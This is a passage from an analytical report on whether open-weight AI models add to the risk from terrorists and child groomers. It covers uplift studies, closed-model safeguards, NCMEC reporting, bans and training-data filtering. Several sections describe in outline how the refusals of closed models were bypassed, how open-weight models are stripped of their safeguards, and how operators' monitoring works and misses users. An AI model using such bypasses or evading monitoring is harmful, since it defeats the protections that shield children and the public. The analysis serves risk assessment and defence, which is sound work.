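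The advice allegedly changed how an armed force fought, which goes well beyond anything in the five cases. But the claim is based on fighters' memories, and commanders who keep losing men in mass assaults may well think of using smaller units without AI advice. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Juelich acknowledges the limits of her research and thinks AI may currently help such groups only with planning and troubleshooting.

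The two groups already had weapons, explosives and experienced fighters, so they could test advice and discard it if it failed. The lone attacker in the original scenario usually has only one attempt. Evidence that AI helps such groups troubleshoot is therefore weak evidence that it can enable a novice to carry out a bombing. It does count in favour of premise 1 for organised groups, and Heath is among those who regard AI as a force multiplier for terrorists.

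### Which models attackers have used

None of the attacks in Windsor, Las Vegas, Palm Springs, Pirkkala, Tumbler Ridge or Zürich is known to have involved an open-weight model. Accounts of five of the six name a closed service: Replika at Windsor and ChatGPT at the other four, though the Pirkkala claim comes from the attacker and the Zürich one is an allegation. The application used at Palm Springs is unidentified. Tech Against Terrorism's announcement gives the number of tools in its tracker but doesn't separate open from closed ones, so it is unknown how many of the 30 or more cases involved open-weight models.

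Broekaert and Webber write that plotters are turning to "freely available AI products", which more likely means chatbots that anyone can use without paying than open-weight models. Small Wars Journal, summarising the same research, calls the products commercial models.

One explanation for the lack of open-weight cases is that attackers use whatever is convenient. Terrorist groups usually adopt technology that is already on sale and widely used, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. ChatGPT is free and already on many people's phones, whereas running a model at home means choosing one, installing it and putting up with worse answers.

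The Las Vegas case supports this explanation well. Livelsberger believed that people were following him and wanted a phone that nobody could trace to him, but he typed his questions into a service that recorded them. The boy in Pirkkala asked an AI product about concealing evidence. Fear of detection did not deter either of them, although Hall expected it to keep terrorists away from online models, and it may deter some.

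The other explanation is that attackers do use open-weight models and nobody finds out. Several of the known cases were discovered through records that a privately run model would not have produced. For example, OpenAI's systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge account.

This explanation is more persuasive for plots that police never discover than for attacks that they investigate. After an attack, investigators usually seize the attacker's devices, and in Las Vegas they were examining a laptop, a phone and a smartwatch. A language model is a very large file, and the software that runs it often saves conversations. A careful person could delete the model and the conversations, but most of the attackers described here were not careful, and some wanted people to read their manifestos. If many of them had been running their own models, police who knew what to look for would probably have found at least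 a few by now.

These cases are too few to show how often attackers use open-weight models. The accounts name the product in only four of the attacks, leaving out Chail's, which took place before capable open-weight chatbots existed. If one in five attackers used an open-weight model, and police were as likely to discover this as the use of a closed model, there would still be about a 40% chance that none of the four had used one. The absence of open-weight cases therefore rules out that nearly all attackers use these models, but not that a substantial minority do.

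The evidence also lags behind events. The Zürich allegations emerged in a prosecution after the attack, and cases from late 2026 may not reach a court until 2027 or later. Attackers' habits could have changed by then, particularly if they have heard that OpenAI now refers more users to the police. Those referrals will also distort the count, because they can reveal plots that involve closed services but not those that involve a model running on a private computer. Closed models may therefore make up an even larger share of recorded cases even if attackers are switching to open ones.

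## How much a model adds to what an abuser or attacker could do anyway

Livelsberger could have found fireworks for sale without ChatGPT, and Chown used an ordinary translation service to write to children in Russian and Polish. Premise 2 is that a capable model gives offenders more than they could get without it. Testing that premise means estimating what the same people would have managed without the model, which nobody can observe in a real case.

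### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could achieve without it. For a group of people attempting the same task, it is a subtraction:

*uplift = share who succeed with the model − share who succeed without it*

The result can be negative, since a model that is confidently wrong may leave a novice worse off than a good manual would.

Marginal risk is the extra risk from releasing a model openly, compared with a stated alternative:

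*marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm under the alternative*

Expected harm depends on how many people attempt the crime, what share of them succeed and how much damage each success does. Uplift concerns only the share who succeed. A chatbot could also lead to more attempts by encouraging someone who was wavering, even if it taught him nothing.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, similarly defines marginal risk as the increase in risk "beyond that already posed by existing models or other technologies".

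People use the word "uplift" inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists definitions that contradict one another. The research institute RAND counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute means help with harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has applied it to differences between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. For Tech Against Terrorism, a model gives uplift when its answer contains more information than a web search would have found. Such an answer wouldn't necessarily make a crime more likely to succeed.

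### A worked example

Suppose 100 people each want to commit the same crime, and a developer is about to publish a new open-weight model. With the model, 16 of the 100 would succeed. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What the 100 people could use otherwise | How many would succeed | Extra successes with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines alone | 10 | 6 |
| A closed model | 13 | 3 |
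| An older open-weight model | 15 | 1 |

An opponent of the release could say that the new model lets 60% more offenders succeed, while the developer could say 7%. Both would be right, because they agree about what the model can do and only use different baselines. Premise 2 is about whether models help offenders more than older sources do, so the right baseline for it is search alone. The other two rows matter for premise 4, which is about whether withholding a particular model would achieve much.

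The table assumes that all 100 people use the same tool, but real offenders use different ones. Suppose that before the release, 40 use search alone, 50 use a closed model and 10 use the older open-weight model. On average, 12 would succeed. If only the 10 open-weight users switch to the new model, the average rises to 12.1. If everyone switches, it rises to 16. The same model's marginal risk could therefore be 0.1 or 4 extra crimes, depending on which offenders switch, and testing the model can't predict who will.

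The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can also accumulate. If five more developers each publish a model that adds one success, each could say that its own release made almost no difference, but together they raise the total from 15 to 20, twice what search alone allows.

When OpenAI was preparing to release an open-weight model in August 2025, it had to choose what to compare the model with. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) judged the model's biological capabilities to be below those of the company's closed model o3 and at most slightly above those of existing open models. They used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what a determined person might extract from the public version. If they had assumed that o3's safeguards usually hold, the o3 baseline would have been lower and the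 open model would have looked riskier.

On at least one test, using an open model rather than a closed one as the baseline made little difference. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model scored 1.2 percentage points below its closed one on practical biological knowledge, and that two Chinese open models did about as well.

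OpenAI did compare its model with existing tools. Most evaluations still don't do this systematically, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which adds that a comparison on the day of release can't establish how much harm the model might cause later.

### Six steps for assessing the risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for making these comparisons explicit. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the method could support either side. The examples from the two scenarios are not from the paper.

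1. Identify the threat, including who the offender is and what resources he has. A man grooming one child and a gang extorting hundreds of teenagers need separate analyses.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Grooming and knife attacks are both much older than chatbots.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as platforms that report suspicious contact with children and shops that report suspicious purchases of chemicals.
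4. Give evidence of marginal risk, meaning what open models add once those risks and defences are taken into account.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Four studies, on malware, disinformation, biological weapons and scam emails tailored to the victim, offered no evidence on step 4. The biological study, for example, didn't compare a model's answers with what was already on the internet. The study of scam emails showed that models could write them cheaply, but not that the emails would get past the filters in email services and operating systems. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that studies with such gaps could still be correct, but weren't enough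 to show that open models had increased the risk.

The only complete study was about child sexual abuse material. As a baseline, it found that less than 1% of the material on the forums examined was photorealistic and computer-made. It then traced most of the computer-made material to open image models, described the extra work this material created for moderators and police, and assessed possible defences and their shortcomings. Bommasani's later remark to Tech Brew that abuse images and intimate images "stand alone" is consistent with this result.

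One common proposal is to require licenses for models that take enormous computing power to train. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) points out that this would miss the image models behind the best-documented harm, because they take far less to train.

None of the seven studies was about grooming or conventional attacks. The one on scam emails comes closest to grooming, and the evidence on grooming has the same gap. *CAREBench* measured whether models would write a grooming script, but not whether the script would get past a wary child, a parent or a platform's moderators.

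Chown's case shows why step 2 matters. To assess fairly what a language model would have added, we have to start from how much he did without one. A model might have made his Russian sound more like a teenager's and spared him some copying and pasting. It could also have kept conversations going while he worked or slept. That would probably have been its largest contribution, because he had limited time to write messages himself. If he had run the model privately, it would also have kept his text out of the translation service's records.

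Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of openness and can't cover unanticipated harms. The method also doesn't settle who has the burden of proof. When evidence on step 4 is missing, supporters of a release can argue that nobody has shown it to be dangerous, while opponents can argue that it is irreversible and should wait until someone has shown it to be safe. That evidence is still missing, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

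### Information that is already online

Sceptics often reply to warnings about terrorist use that anyone determined enough could find the same information with a search engine. OpenAI said something similar after the Las Vegas explosion. Kapoor and colleagues note that a model can give accurate information about pathogens that is also freely available on the internet.

Adam Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, built a comparison with web search into its benchmark. For each request, software ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could have found in a similar amount of time. Testers then graded how far the model's answer went beyond that. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models went beyond the public information at least once. Nine of them gave technically accurate instructions that someone could act on.

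This comparison is much better than asserting that the information is or isn't online. The baseline may even be demanding, because automated searching is probably more thorough than most would-be attackers would manage. But exceeding it once is easy for a model that answered about 92 requests across all subjects, and the two stripped models were presumably among the 15. The result shows that models sometimes go beyond a web search. The benchmark's overall figure of about a third of answers is a more useful measure of how often they do.

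The baseline also leaves out other people and the material they share privately. The man accused of supplying the Palm Springs bomber allegedly had his own notes on explosives. An attacker with such a contact might gain little from a model that outperforms the open web, but an attacker without one might gain a lot, as Hall also expected.

Hadley's other answer is that small nudges add up over a long exchange, whereas the objection is based on a single disclosure that suddenly enables someone to build a bomb. A model that refuses to give instructions may still correct a misunderstanding, help justify the choice of target, ease a doubt or make the user feel that someone takes his project seriously. Hadley sees a big difference between a manual on a website and a model that rewrites it in private, adds to it and coaches the reader.

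A search engine can't offer encouragement, so comparing a chatbot with one misses part of what Hadley describes. A sympathetic person is a better comparison, and extremists have been finding such people online for decades. Hadley's benchmark can't support his claim about nudges, because it used single questions with no follow-ups. Chail's 5,000 messages partly fit the claim, though he had made his plan before he sent the first one. But Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot barely changed people's opinions. A would-be attacker may be looking for encouragement, though, which their participants weren't.

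### Efficiency and transformation

In May 2026 three scholars at Coventry University argued in detail that people overstate the risk of terrorists using generative AI. They began with the concept of an affordance, which is what a tool allows a particular user to do, whether or not its designer intended it. They then took two existing checklists of what makes a technology attractive to terrorists or other violent groups and grouped the 19 traits on them under capability, availability and effect. They acknowledged that nobody has tested and validated either checklist.

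Language models do well on availability because they are cheap or free and easy to use. On capability, the scholars found gains in speed and scale but little that terrorists couldn't do before. Terrorists could already research a target from a laptop, and a model mainly helps them make better use of the information they find. Its tendency to make things up may cause them problems. Lack of skill is still a barrier to unconventional weapons. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s and has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability. On effect, the scholars doubted that more propaganda would recruit many more people, since attention is scarce and everyone else can now produce more content too.

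The scholars also argued that terrorists have historically been early to adopt new means of communication, from newspapers to social media, but have usually carried out attacks with whatever is cheap, easy and at hand. Political leaders warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and then of devastating cyberattacks, while terrorists were turning to knives and vehicles. No one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. The scholars warned that time and money spent on hypothetical dangers can't be spent on real ones.

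Hadley himself complains that speculative catastrophes take money that should go to addressing existing harms. But he thinks a model stripped of its safeguards is the kind of tool terrorists like. He finds that such a model, run on private hardware, meets most of the scholars' criteria because it is cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect.

This argument gives a reason to expect terrorists to adopt models stripped of their safeguards, but not to expect the models to make their attacks deadlier or more likely to succeed. The models that are cheap and simple to run at home are also small and make more mistakes, which counts against them because reliability is one of the traits on the checklists.

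Whether a model only makes offenders more efficient or lets them do something new matters less than the dispute suggests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that police have a 5% chance each month of discovering a plot. A plot that takes six months to prepare would have a 74% chance of escaping discovery, and one that takes three months would have an 86% chance. A model that halved the preparation time would therefore let about one-sixth more plots reach the day of the attack, even if the plotters had learned to do nothing new. If they used a closed service that reported them to the police, fewer plots could reach that day.

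Efficiency matters even more in extortion, where writing to twice as many teenagers in a day may produce twice as many victims. Even if the scholars are right about bombings, their conclusion may therefore give little reassurance about crimes against children, which they weren't writing about.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hadley and the scholars disagree partly about whether people with a model do better than people without one, which researchers can measure, at least in other fields. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and paid them to attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

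The study randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. They had to work out the methods without instruction and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

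The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

| Completion of the three central tasks | With models | Internet only | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% | +21.6 points |
| Forecast by biology experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% | +15.0 points |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points |

The result is four people against five, so the negative sign means nothing. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, much lower than Hong and colleagues had intended. The trial can't show that models made no difference, but it shows that a group of informed people had expected far too much of novices with a model.

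Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that access lowered the chance, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

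The participants' experience may explain why the benefit was modest. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle equipment. The models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better on the cell-growing task. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think them less useful, while participants without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

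Researchers disagree about how to treat a result like this. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how a model changes what people do rather than seek a statistical verdict. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would require stronger statistical evidence than usual before anyone claims a new effect. None of the trial's differences in task completion would meet that standard. The descriptive approach has some value for policy, since it's worth knowing if a novice gets further before failing. But with 22 steps to choose from, researchers can easily find whatever they were looking for, so the approach works best when they commit to their measures in advance.

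The trial bears on premise 2 more directly than any test of a model's answers, because its control group had the sources that people could use anyway. None of the models was open-weight, so the trial measured uplift rather than the marginal risk of publishing weights. The companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, were off, so the models were somewhat more like ones stripped of their safeguards. The earlier studies that Bommasani described to Tech Brew, by OpenAI, RAND and the UK's AI Safety Institute, had also generally found no statistically significant advantage over tools such as a search engine.

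However, the result is already old, because developers have released much stronger models since the summer of 2025 and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. The laboratory was also fully equipped and stocked, so the trial did not test whether participants could obtain materials.

### Why grooming and attack planning have no such trial

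Nobody has published a comparable trial for either scenario. Researchers cannot ethically test grooming messages on children or have volunteers carry out attacks. Volunteers could write attack plans without carrying them out, but a good plan would itself be dangerous, and researchers couldn't tell whether an unused plan would have succeeded. Volunteers also lack an attacker's motives and fears.

Part of the explanation may be a lack of interest. According to GNET, AI companies concentrate on cyberattacks, the most destructive weapons and models that escape control, and pay too little attention to terrorist exploitation. Biology has also attracted funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It was one of the laboratory trial's two funders, neither of which had authority over the trial's design.

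The evidence researchers might use instead is weak. If terrorist attacks occur independently, an annual total like the EU's 45 will vary by about seven from year to year through chance alone. A 10% increase caused by AI would add only four or five attacks, too few to detect in the annual totals. There are far more reports of online enticement, but the change in American reporting law has distorted the count.

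The romance-scam experiment by Gressel and colleagues is the best template for an ethical study of grooming. An ethics board approved deceiving participants about the AI partner because the risks were no greater than those of everyday messaging and the study would not have worked without deception. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress and banned links and images. Software checked the chats for worrying words, people reviewed them twice a day, and the researchers could stop a conversation. They told participants the truth as soon as the study ended and offered to delete their data, and nobody came to harm.

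But that experiment compared a model with a person, so it shows whether a model could replace a scammer, not how much uplift it would give one. Researchers could test premise 2 better by randomly assigning human partners to write alone, with a translation service or with a language model, and then comparing how far adults trusted them and did what they asked. About 150 participants in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 18% to 32%, half the gap that Gressel and colleagues found. Researchers could also measure how many conversations one person can sustain with and without a model. This matters more for extortion, and measuring it doesn't require deceiving anyone.

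Such a study would still leave open whether findings in adults apply to children. Specialist police officers and child protection workers could help with that by judging anonymised transcripts without knowing which ones a model had helped to write. Their judgments wouldn't show how a child would react, but unlike most volunteers in university experiments, they have seen real cases.

A study of attack planning could follow the design of the laboratory trial but use a harmless task. Volunteers might organise a complicated event against a deadline, or build an unfamiliar but safe device from parts they have to find themselves. Finding the parts would cover the stage that Hong and colleagues left out. The task would test planning and practical skill but not secrecy or willingness to kill, so the results would be most relevant to technically difficult attacks and have very little bearing on stabbings.

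Police could improve the evidence by recording whether each device they seize after an attack or a grooming offence held a language model, which one it was and what the offender used it for. They would need to record the devices without a model too, because almost all the cases recorded so far involve AI. Without other cases for comparison, nobody can tell whether offenders who use a model succeed more often than those who don't. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because offenders who choose to use a model may differ from the rest in skill or determination.

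## What is lost when a model's weights are published

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can enforce refusals, monitor how people use the model, report or ban those who misuse it, and withdraw the model altogether. A developer can't do any of these once other people have downloaded the weights. Premise 3 is that publishing the weights removes these safeguards permanently. How much that matters depends on how well the safeguards work on closed services.

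### Refusals

People who download an open-weight model can remove its trained refusals. The operator of a closed model can add classifiers that block requests and answers that look dangerous. The classifiers run on the operator's servers, so a user may get past them but can't delete them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company fixed a weakness in one of its models, though the example concerns hacking rather than child abuse or terrorism. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Within weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and covers everyone who uses the model. The developer of an open-weight model could publish an improved version but couldn't make anyone install it, and some offenders who make abuse images still use a model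 from 2022.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably innocent, so that a user who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. This safety margin would be tolerable for bomb-making, which few people need to ask about, but much harder to set for grooming, because many grooming messages look like ones that teenagers, parents and novelists write every day.

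In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it suspects that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to attempts to bypass its refusals. People will therefore get round the refusals of closed models too, but the operator of a closed model has the advantage of being able to repair them afterwards.

That advantage matters more when developers can't fully test a model before release. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that US law makes it illegal to test models with CSAM, even if it is simulated. The operator of a closed model can fix a weakness after seeing people exploit it, but the developer of an open model has to find it before release. The legal problem is smaller for grooming messages, which researchers can test for with prompts that stop short of explicit abuse, as *CAREBench*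 did.

### Watching how people use a model

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be planning violence. Automated systems scan what people write and flag possible violations. Trained staff then read the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and decide whether to dismiss it, ban the user or investigate further. OpenAI notes that a message may seem harmless on its own but worrying as part of a pattern across several conversations.

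The most valuable thing an operator can do about either scenario is probably to notice patterns across a user's questions. A groomer or an attacker can ask many questions that are innocuous on their own, and the boy in Pirkkala reportedly made hundreds of searches. When a model runs on the user's own computer, nobody else can see the pattern.

It is much less clear how often operators notice in time, because they can't count the people they miss. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and groups them under cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the copying of its models' abilities. It has no heading for terrorism or child abuse, although the conventional weapons cases could overlap with terrorism. Anthropic chose the cases because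 they were notable, so they aren't a representative sample of what its users do. In one of them, a hacker kept using a victim's stolen access key to an AI service for about three weeks, which is long enough for an extortionist to contact a great many teenagers.

In its account of child exploitation, OpenAI reports that its staff see some users upload abuse images and ask for detailed descriptions of them. Others try to draw the model into sexual role-play based on such images, or ask for stories that sexualise children. The company also forbids grooming, but none of the patterns it describes involves a user drafting messages to a real child.

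Perhaps few groomers use ChatGPT for this, or their requests may look too innocent to notice. In the second case, switching to an open-weight model would give them little extra secrecy.

Monitoring also reduces every other user's privacy. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable 5's customers for 30 days to investigate bypasses, and it admits that this policy has hurt its relations with them.

### Reports to NCMEC

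The large AI companies now file many reports of suspected child sexual exploitation with NCMEC. OpenAI's total for the first half of 2024 comes from its reply to a US senator, the total for the same period of 2025 from its report on child safety, and that for 2026 from its *Trust & transparency* page.

| January to June | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
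| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

The number of reports rose about 79-fold in the first of those years and by 69% in the next. More offenders would produce a rise, but so would more users, more ways to upload pictures and better detection, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. They also don't show the number of offenders, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image and sends supplementary reports when it learns more about a serious case, such as continuing abuse of a child.

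Anthropic's figures are more useful here because they are broken down by type. The company filed 15,079 reports in the first half of the year (Anthropic, 2026). In 12,614 of them, software had matched an upload to a known abuse image, and in another 2,018 a classifier had flagged a suspected new one. Only 193, or 1.3%, concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. Even if all 193 were about grooming, that would be roughly one a day from a service with many millions of users, and a report could be filed without the user having asked the model to write anything.

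NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives "chat-based grooming or abuse" as an example of the 3,000 AI-related reports in its residual category. This wording is closer to Francis's reading, but NCMEC's totals still don't show how many of the reports were about grooming.

Company reporting works mainly against people who upload abuse images or try to make them. These reports matter a lot because someone who uploads such an image to a chatbot may be abusing a child himself, and the report may be the first that police hear of him. If he runs a private model instead, as members of the dark-web forums prefer to, no company will report him.

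Some reports help police much less than others because nobody can tell where the offence took place, so NCMEC can't refer them to a particular force. NCMEC lists 12 companies whose reports had this problem more than half the time in 2025. Four are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. NCMEC saw significant improvement from Amazon and X.AI early in 2026.

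### Bans and referrals to the police

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The bans cover every breach of its terms, including use from countries where it doesn't offer the service, and the company doesn't publish how many involved violence or children. The figure shows that the operator of a closed model can cut people off on a very large scale, but it isn't evidence that many of them were dangerous.

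About 398,000 of the banned users appealed, and Anthropic reinstated 42,000 (11%) of them. If it was wrong as often about the users who didn't appeal, it banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. The true number is probably lower, since people who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal.

A banned user can also open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. OpenAI had a system for catching people who return after a ban, but it missed her. An OpenAI vice-president admitted to the Canadian government that the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public (O'Leary, 2026).

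Referring a user to the police could stop an attack that banning the user would not. OpenAI now notifies the police when it judges that a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a date. Neither company gives the number of these referrals on its transparency page, so outsiders can't tell how often they happen or prove justified.

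Police can also ask for records. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests from authorities for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in response to 62. It received 146 such requests in the following six months. The requests cover all kinds of crime and are few for a service of that size. But investigators can use the records to see what a suspect asked and when, and no company would have these records if the suspect had used a private model.

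### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that it gave to a few trusted partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

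An operator can clearly withdraw a closed model quickly and completely, but it is less clear that this withdrawal made anyone safer. The government was reacting to the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic, which opposed the order and had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, tested eight other models and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. One was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. A hacker who wanted this particular help could have got it elsewhere throughout those 19 days.

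An abuser or a would-be attacker would have had even less trouble. Ordinary grooming messages and advice on simple attacks don't depend on a flaw in one new model, and anyone who lost access to Fable 5 could have opened another chatbot. An operator is also unlikely to shut down a model that a huge number of people use lawfully because a few others use it to groom children. Smaller restrictions, such as X's limits on Grok's photo editing, are more realistic.

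Being able to withdraw a model would matter most if it turned out to have a dangerous ability that nobody had noticed before release. The developer of an open-weight model could take down its own copy, but there would be no one the government could order to delete the rest.

### Open-weight models on publicly reachable computers

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, gives some idea of what happens to models after release. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days they found 175,108 computers in 130 countries that ran open-weight models through one popular program and were accessible to anyone on the internet. They saw 36% of these computers only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

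The study's most quoted figure, 7.5%, applies to only about a quarter of the models observed. The researchers could read the system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, only for that quarter, according to Reuters' report in Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. They judged that 7.5% of that quarter could enable harmful activity, which is about 2% of all the models observed. The rate among the other three-quarters may have been higher or lower.

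The harms included hate speech, scams, hacking and, in some cases, CSAM. The researchers read instructions rather than conversations, so 7.5% isn't the share of models that somebody had used for a crime.

They also found at least 201 computers, about one in 870, whose instructions explicitly removed the model's safeguards. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because most instructions were hidden. A model whose safeguards had already been stripped out might not appear in the count either, since it needs no such instruction.

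These numbers cannot be used to estimate how many groomers or terrorists run their own models. The study would have missed any computer kept off the public internet, and someone who wants to hide what he is doing has good reason to keep his off it.

The study is better evidence about control. SentinelLABS concluded that no central authority could switch these models off. Many of the computers running them were on home internet connections, and the researchers couldn't determine the network type for nearly a fifth. But about 32% were hosted by the largest cloud companies, which can shut down a customer's machine. Many other people use open-weight models through a company's website or app, where the company can filter content, monitor use and ban users much as OpenAI does. Publication ends the developer's control over the model, but these companies could still exercise some control over how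 their customers use it.

Premise 3 is true of all four safeguards when an offender runs a copy on his own computer. The loss is most serious with people who upload or request abuse images, because closed services have been shown to catch them. It is also serious with attackers who give themselves away over weeks or months, if the operator acts on what it sees. There is little evidence that closed services would have stopped a groomer whose requests look innocent.

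### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer that can't protect a model after release could try to make it less dangerous beforehand. Developers train a model to refuse after it already has the knowledge, which is one reason refusals don't last. If the model never learned the dangerous material, a user couldn't recover it by removing the refusals.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology relevant to weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. They worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models. Their software searched the training documents for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents used late in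 training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filtering, and tested them on harmless questions that stood in for dangerous knowledge. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense were about as good as the unfiltered model's.

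To test whether the effect of filtering would last, the researchers trained the filtered models on 24,453 documents about the forbidden subjects for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Earlier defences had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best alternative tested. It also survived further training on unrelated text, which quickly undid one of the rival methods. This matters because companies often fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes and could weaken a safeguard without meaning to.

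These results are the best evidence against the words "for good" in premise 3, but they have limits. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much computing, and that anyone able to do 100 could probably do thousands more. They think good training documents would be harder to obtain, since the harmless set they used, with its accompanying tests, cost over $200,000 to make. They don't know how much data a malicious user would need. Their models were also small and weak by current standards, and multiple-choice questions can't show whether someone could carry out a task.

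Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information, because the filtered models could use a passage that contained the answer. Adding another defence helped, but none of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage might not need the model, though Hadley's point about coaching applies here too.

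### Why filtering suits weapons better than grooming

Other researchers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data with disappointing results. Their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that fits both sets of results. They suggest that removing a small number of documents can remove precise scientific knowledge because it comes only from those documents, whereas a model can pick up toxicity or a willingness to help with harm from almost anywhere because neither requires precise knowledge.

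They don't discuss grooming, but by their reasoning, filtering training data would work poorly against it. A message that wins a child's trust may contain a compliment, a shared interest, sympathy about a strict parent and a request to keep something private. Models learn to write these from novels, advice columns and ordinary conversation. A developer could leave out offenders' manuals and records of real grooming, and probably should, since these may teach particular tactics. But a model that couldn't write or translate a warm message in a teenager's style would be useless for many other purposes.

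Attack planning falls somewhere in between. A developer might be able to filter out instructions for making explosives, which are specialist knowledge, but much of the underlying chemistry has lawful uses, and O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering only on biology. A knife attack requires little specialist knowledge that a developer could remove. Choosing a target, organising a timetable, avoiding attention and encouraging someone who is having doubts all draw on general knowledge and reasoning.

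Filtering training data would therefore help most against unconventional weapons, which are not the usual terrorist scenario, and somewhat against bombs. By 2025, several leading developers had said that they filter harmful content from training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what it removed or how it judged the results, so outsiders couldn't tell how much protection the filtering provided.

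### Testing safeguards before release

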